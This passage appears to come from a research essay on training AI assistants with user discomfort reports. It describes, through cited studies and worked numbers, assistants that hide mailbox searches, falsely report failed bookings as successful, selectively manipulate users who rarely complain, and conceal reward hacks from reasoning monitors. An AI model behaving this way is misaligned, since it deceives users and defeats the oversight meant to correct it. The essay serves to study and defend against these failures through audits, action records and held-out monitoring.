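The researchers used these judgements in two ways. They gave a judge model the annotations and explanations for a request before it scored new answers to that request, and they trained a reward model on people's preferences and leak labels. They also ran Lan's method for comparison. The table shows the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, with a prompt that did not mention privacy.

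| Training | Answers with a leak | Answers with an omission | Answers with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Lan's keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on preferences and leak labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Lan's method and the trained reward model both cut leaks partly by leaving out more of what the task needed. The helpfulness scores on PrivacyLens had not shown this for Lan's method. Only the judge that read people's reasons reduced leaks without increasing omissions, and two thirds of the answers still had a leak, an omission or both.

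If a developer labelled logs only for overreach, the assistant could learn to avoid breaking norms by doing less of what users asked. The labelling sheet should therefore also record whether the assistant left out something the user needed, and training should penalise those omissions.

The judge's success also suggests asking labellers for their reasons and giving those reasons to the model that assigns rewards. If a labeller only marks the sick-leave log "broken", a reward model could learn that clinics are forbidden. It would be less likely to make this mistake if the labeller also explained that nobody had asked for the booking.

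### Whose discomfort counts

Any design that averages discomfort can overlook a minority. Suppose an assistant often draws medical conclusions from people's email. The 90 percent of users who are healthy have a discomfort of 0.05, because the assistant has little to find, while the 10 percent with a chronic illness have a discomfort of 0.8. The overall average is 0.125, which is below a cap of 0.2 even though most of the chronically ill users object.

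The developer could apply the cap to each group separately, but it would then need to know which users are chronically ill, and inferring that from their email would be the conduct they object to. It could instead recruit chronically ill volunteers, as with vignettes, and use their answers to set a rule for everyone. However, small groups give imprecise results, and this method protects only the groups the developer thinks to recruit.

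A minority can also have too much influence. If one user in 20 reports discomfort in half of all innocent interactions and everyone else does so in 2.6 percent, the overall false alarm rate is 5 percent, and those few users produce half of the false alarms. The developer could compare each person's reports with how they usually feel about actions they plainly requested. This would stop a few wary people from shaping everyone's assistant, but some of them may have good reason to be wary. One might be hiding from a violent former partner, for example. Wary users' reports should still go to labellers, even if they count for less in an average.

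People who react often also shape the model for people who do not. Hearts on Meta AI were concentrated in areas such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing, yet training on them made the chatbot's tone more cheerful in general. Paid annotators are not a neutral substitute. Those who judged the *PrivacyAlign* answers lived in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English. Tamber and colleagues warn that disagreement between annotators may reflect legitimate differences in privacy norms, which a single reward would hide.

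For matters that concern only the user, the developer does not need to settle such differences. It can give each user $u$ a personal threshold $t_u$ and let the assistant act only if

$$D_u \le t_u$$

where $D_u$ is the discomfort that the reward model predicts for that person. One user may be happy for the assistant to remember their children's names, while another may not. Lan suggests something similar for norms, with lists of restricted information that each user or organisation can change.

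A monthly question would produce at most 12 answers per person per year, too few to estimate a threshold for every kind of conduct. The developer would have to ask people directly what they want and use a cautious default for those who don't reply. It should also check the thresholds from time to time, because someone who seems tolerant may only have given up objecting.

Personal thresholds are unsuitable when the conduct could harm someone else. The user whose assistant revealed a colleague's pregnancy was grateful for the tip, so a system that followed that user's threshold would learn to reveal more secrets of that kind. For conduct that affects other people, the assistant should have to meet the norms that labellers have established, and a user could make it stricter but not more lenient.

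Some information belongs to more than one person. If a user lets the assistant discuss their inherited illness with an insurance company, the assistant may also reveal something about the health of the user's sister, who never agreed to that.

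## What happens when a model is trained to avoid discomfort

Users can report only what they notice. If discomfort reports lower an assistant's score in training, the assistant can reduce those reports and raise its score either by overreaching less or by making its overreach harder to notice.

### The chance of being noticed

Suppose that searching the sick-leave user's old messages improves the email and adds 0.1 to its approval, but that a user who notices the search takes off 0.4. If $q$ is the chance that the user notices, the search changes the average score by

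$$0.1 - 0.4q$$

Overreach pays whenever $q$ is below a quarter.

| What the assistant does | Chance the user notices | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and mentions something it found | 60% | −0.14 |
| Does not search | None | 0 |
| Searches and drops a vague hint | 25% | 0 |
| Searches and mentions nothing | 5% | +0.08 |

An assistant that starts in the top row would gain 0.14 by giving up the search, but 0.22 by searching without mentioning it. During training, the model writes many versions of the email, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Versions without the sentence "I saw that your flare-ups have been worse this month" score higher, so the model learns to leave it out, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

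A heavier penalty for noticed overreach makes it harder for a model to gain reward by overreaching, but it also increases the reward for hiding it. With a 2-point penalty, overreach would raise the model's expected reward only if fewer than one user in 20 noticed. Cutting the chance of being noticed from 60 to 5 percent would add 1.1 points to the expected reward, compared with 0.22 under a 0.4-point penalty.

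The developer may mistake concealment for progress. Suppose an assistant searches the mailbox for 100 of every 1,000 emails, and half of the affected users notice and complain. One update halves the number of searches, which leaves 25 complaints. Another leaves the searches unchanged but halves the chance that users notice, which also leaves 25. The formula above deducts a total of 5 points for the searches after the first update and none after the second, so training would favour the second.

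There is some evidence that models respond to the chance of being caught. *Why do models task game* examines "task gaming", in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. It finds that DeepSeek v4 Pro's task gaming depends partly on what the model believes about oversight and the grader's capability.

### Target's coupons

Companies have faced the same choice with their customers. Charles Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (The New York Times, 2012) explains why Target wanted to identify pregnant customers. New parents' shopping habits are unusually easy to change, and Target wanted to reach them before other companies, which start advertising as soon as the baby arrives because birth records are usually public.

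Coupons for baby food can unnerve a woman who hasn't yet told her family that she is pregnant. Vice's *Target Knows You're Pregnant* retells Duhigg's report that Target mixed its baby advertisements with ones for lawnmowers and light bulbs, so that women would assume everyone had received the same mailing. This removed the sign that would have made customers uneasy, but Target still inferred the pregnancy and used it to sell things.

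The most famous part of the story is disputed. A father reportedly stormed into a Target store near Minneapolis with coupons the company had sent his teenage daughter, who turned out to be pregnant. MPR News' *What companies know about your shopping habits* (2012) attributes the account to an employee who took part in the conversation. Critics deny that Target worked out the pregnancy before the father did. Even if the visit happened, one correct mailing proves little, since Target may have sent similar coupons to many women who were not pregnant. The account of the mixed coupons also rests on Duhigg's reporting. It illustrates the incentive clearly but is weak evidence of how well the disguise worked.

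At Target, people had to think of the disguise and approve it. Nobody has to do either when a training score rewards it.

### Learning from people who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out the problem mathematically. Standard preference learning assumes that people see everything the assistant did. In their model, people see only an observation $o(s)$ of what really happened, $s$, and form a belief $B$ about the rest. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns

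$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here $G(s')$ is the true value to the person of each thing that might have happened. Training therefore favours what looks best to someone with those beliefs, which may not be what is best for them.

For example, a plain email might be worth 1.0 to the user, and a better one 1.1 if the model wrote it without searching the mailbox, or 0.7 if it did search. The user can't see whether the model searched but thinks there is a 10 percent chance it did, so the better email looks worth 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 1.06. Training will favour it over the plain email even if every such email involves a search, as long as the user's estimate stays below 25 percent, the same threshold as before.

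Lang and colleagues name two ways training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the assistant scores better by making people overestimate its work. In overjustification, it reduces how much people underestimate its work, but in a way that leaves them worse off. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

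The central theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observation. Suppose one assistant is the best possible according to the learned scores but not in truth, and another is truly the best but not according to those scores. By the theorem, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second.

Wary users can cause overjustification. If users suspect a hidden search behind 30 percent of emails, they will mark down every email by 0.12 on average, including those that involved no hidden search. An honest assistant could win back those points by attaching a long log to prove that it searched nothing. If the effort of reading the log lowers the score by 0.05, the assistant still gains 0.07, and the user is worse off.

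Another simulation involved an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the person judging it. When that person was not suspicious enough, the assistant learned through training to hide the errors. It stopped hiding them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

Collecting more feedback may not help, because even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of what people believe can leave it unclear what they value. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no rating can show how much people mind that setting. Likewise, comparisons between emails cannot show how much users mind a search that leaves no trace in the emails.

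Lang and colleagues tried correcting the training to account for what people could not see. In three of four simulated cases, the corrected method found the best behaviour where the standard one had failed, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. The correction requires knowing what people believe about the things they can't see, which a developer with millions of users can only estimate. The theorem doesn't show how large the problem is in real products. The problem would disappear for an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves, because that person would discount every email correctly.

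### Models that learned to mislead simulated users

Later that year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues saw such behaviour emerge in language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

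In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned in training to stop doing so. Sometimes it told users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, and sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

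Penalised candour occurs when an assistant is penalised more for being honest about a problem than for the problem itself. Penalising user discomfort would increase the penalty for honesty, because telling a user that a booking has failed, for example, is likely to make them uneasy.

The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second model was less likely to catch. A developer who relies on labellers has a similar problem, because if the labellers recognise only blatant overreach, training on their verdicts may leave subtle overreach in place.

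In a setting that resembled therapy, only 2 percent of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. It learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, giving the other 98 percent suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

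An assistant trained to avoid user discomfort could learn to overreach only with users who rarely complain. Suppose wary users notice half of all mailbox searches and trusting users notice a tenth. Searching would change the score by −0.10 with wary users and +0.06 with trusting ones, so training would favour searching only trusting users' mailboxes. The complaint rate would look excellent because the assistant would no longer search the mailboxes of the users most likely to complain.

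The main weakness of this study is that its users were simulated. It shows what training does if feedback can be gamed, but it doesn't measure how many real people give such feedback, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The same kinds of harm emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now small and old. The researchers cite a concurrent study with real people, in which training on human judgements made models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

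### An accidental penalty at Google

Google has described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (raising a score through unintended shortcuts) suppressed talk of misconduct instead of the misconduct itself. The penalty had accidentally been able to act on the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which developers read for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

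*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's results from a run in which a penalty took the model's reasoning into account. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave more of its hacks unmentioned.

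The parallel with discomfort is close in one respect. The shortcuts presumably kept earning reward, just as searching a mailbox keeps improving the email, so the model benefited from still taking them but no longer mentioning them. But this was one small run outside any production model, and its percentages can't be used to predict what would happen to an assistant. The penalty also acted on the model's reasoning, whereas users mostly react to answers. User reactions are also a rare and noisy signal, but this difference shrinks once a developer trains a reward model to predict discomfort, because that model can score every answer.

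Penalising a model's answers may also affect its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests this with a puzzle about which objects activate a detector. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the model's answer and checked whether it also became rarer in the reasoning. As the title indicates, this can happen. An assistant that learned not to mention a diagnosis to the user might then stop mentioning it in its reasoning, where a labeller could have found it.

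In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks. Penalising the reasoning that the monitor flagged helped at first, but with more training the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. A discomfort penalty could therefore look successful in a short trial and still go wrong later.

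### Other ways to keep users comfortable

An assistant can also avoid discomfort by withholding unwelcome truths. Suppose the sick-leave user attaches the staff handbook, which requires a doctor's note after three days, and this is the user's fourth day off. Mentioning the rule may make the user uneasy, even though it isn't overreach. If the warning raises average approval by 0.02, but one user in ten reports discomfort and each report subtracts 0.4, the warning lowers the average score by 0.02. The assistant would learn to omit it, and the user would have to learn about the rule from the manager.

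Training penalizes admissions of overreach more heavily. If an assistant opens the wrong folder and only 5 percent of users would otherwise notice, plainly admitting it raises that to 100 percent and lowers the assistant's score by 0.38 points.

The developer can detect this by planting equally relevant facts in test tasks, some welcome and some unwelcome. If training makes the assistant mention fewer unwelcome facts but just as many welcome ones, it has learned to avoid bad news. The developer can also make a tool fail, or place a private file where the assistant is likely to open it by mistake, and count how often the assistant reports what happened.

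Soothing explanations that are true but incomplete are harder to detect, because complete explanations also reassure people. The developer can test an explanation by asking users how they feel after reading it and again after seeing what the assistant did. Suppose 5 of 100 users are uneasy when the assistant says it read their messages to match their tone, and 40 are uneasy when they learn that it also saved a diagnosis. The explanation left out most of what they objected to. If an explanation is complete, the two numbers should be close. Another warning sign would be if reassuring explanations became more common when the assistant overreaches than when it does ordinary work.

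Training could also teach an assistant to overreach in small steps so that users get used to it. People can get used to growing access without such training, but a trained assistant could adjust the pace to each user. In the logs, access would then grow soon after a user let something pass and shrink after a complaint. Access would also rise with the age of the account, even among users who ask for the same things.

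Current training methods may be poor at producing such long campaigns. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, the training was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour much beyond what they saw with one or two steps. But a company could produce the same effect by accident if it compared each release only with the previous one. Comparing every release with a fixed old version would reveal the total change.

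### Keeping reports out of training

The simplest protection is to use discomfort reports for monitoring and never for training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to find misbehaviour, because the model will learn to defeat it. He is discussing models' written reasoning, but the argument applies to any detector a model can evade.

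A developer who doesn't train on user discomfort gives up a source of training data and has to correct overreach by other means, such as labellers' verdicts. Baker and colleagues call the similar sacrifice for written reasoning a "monitorability tax".

Keeping only some reports out of training leaves the rest to train on, but it protects against less. Suppose the developer trains on reports from half of users and uses the other half's reports for monitoring. If the assistant has learned to avoid the word "hospital" because the reward model wrongly penalizes it, the second half's reports may show that complaints haven't really fallen. But if the assistant has learned to hide its searches, the second half won't notice them either. For monitoring, the developer needs reports from people who can see more than ordinary users do.

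Release decisions can also make user discomfort a less reliable signal. A company that builds 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the fewest complaints may pick the one that hides overreach best. It is safer to let complaints block a release, much as OpenAI promised to let qualitative signals do after the GPT-4o episode, than to choose a version because it drew the fewest complaints.

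### Showing users what the assistant did

A developer can reduce the reward for concealment by showing users a record of the assistant's actions before asking how they feel. The record might list 43 opened messages, one saved note about an illness and one clinic contacted. Software outside the model should write the record, because an assistant that wrote its own could learn to make it soothing.

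With the original numbers, a search that would otherwise go unnoticed lowers the score by 0.02 if 30 percent of users read the record and recognise the problem, and by 0.14 if 60 percent do.

Most people won't read a long record after every email, and making them do so would be a form of overjustification. The developer could show it to a random sample of users and train only on their reports. Lang and colleagues suggest a related compromise that mixes a few expensive ratings from people who see everything with many cheap ones from people who don't. The assistant must not be able to tell which users will see the record, or it could learn to behave well only with them.

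Records also cause false alarms. An assistant that opens 43 messages to find the manager's address may have done nothing wrong, but the number looks alarming. A record of actions still misses any inference that leaves no trace.

### Auditing whether or not anyone complained

A random audit would usually distinguish the two updates that each drew 25 complaints, since one left 50 mailbox searches per 1,000 emails and the other left 100. A random sample of 500 logs would contain about 25 searches in the first case and about 50 in the second. If two labellers each spent ten minutes on every log, the audit would take about 170 hours of work. If overreach were ten times rarer, the developer would need roughly ten times as many logs and 1,700 hours.

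Audits also reduce users' privacy. A user who objects to an assistant reading their mailbox may object even more to a stranger reading the log. The developer should ask permission, remove names and limit who can see the logs. People who agree to an audit may use the assistant differently from those who refuse, so the audited logs may not represent all users.

If the developer trains on the audits, the assistant may learn to evade the labellers as well. The developer should therefore keep some verdicts out of training and occasionally slip known cases of overreach into the logs to measure how many the labellers catch. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose regular tests of whether a model's written reasoning remains useful for detecting misbehaviour as training methods change. Discomfort reports need similar tests because a detector may stop working as the assistant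 changes.

Comparing audits with complaints over several releases gives the developer the best chance of telling improvement from concealment. The labelling rules and the way of asking users have to stay the same throughout.

| Complaints | Overreach found in audits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Falls | The assistant oversteps less |
| Fall | Stays the same or rises | The assistant hides or explains away its conduct, or users have got used to it |
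| Stay the same | Falls | Most complaints were false alarms, or users have become more alert |
| Rise | Stays the same | The assistant has become more open about its conduct, or users have become more alert |

The developer can separate the explanations in the second row by showing full logs from the old and new versions to people who have used neither. If they object to both equally, the conduct is as bad as before and users have stopped either seeing it or minding it. Showing the same logs to existing users should then distinguish these two explanations, because users who object when they see the logs had not stopped minding the conduct.

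A release that draws more complaints without more overreach may be an improvement. For example, if an assistant starts telling users about searches it used to make silently, complaints will rise at first, and a company that judged the release by complaints alone would withdraw it.
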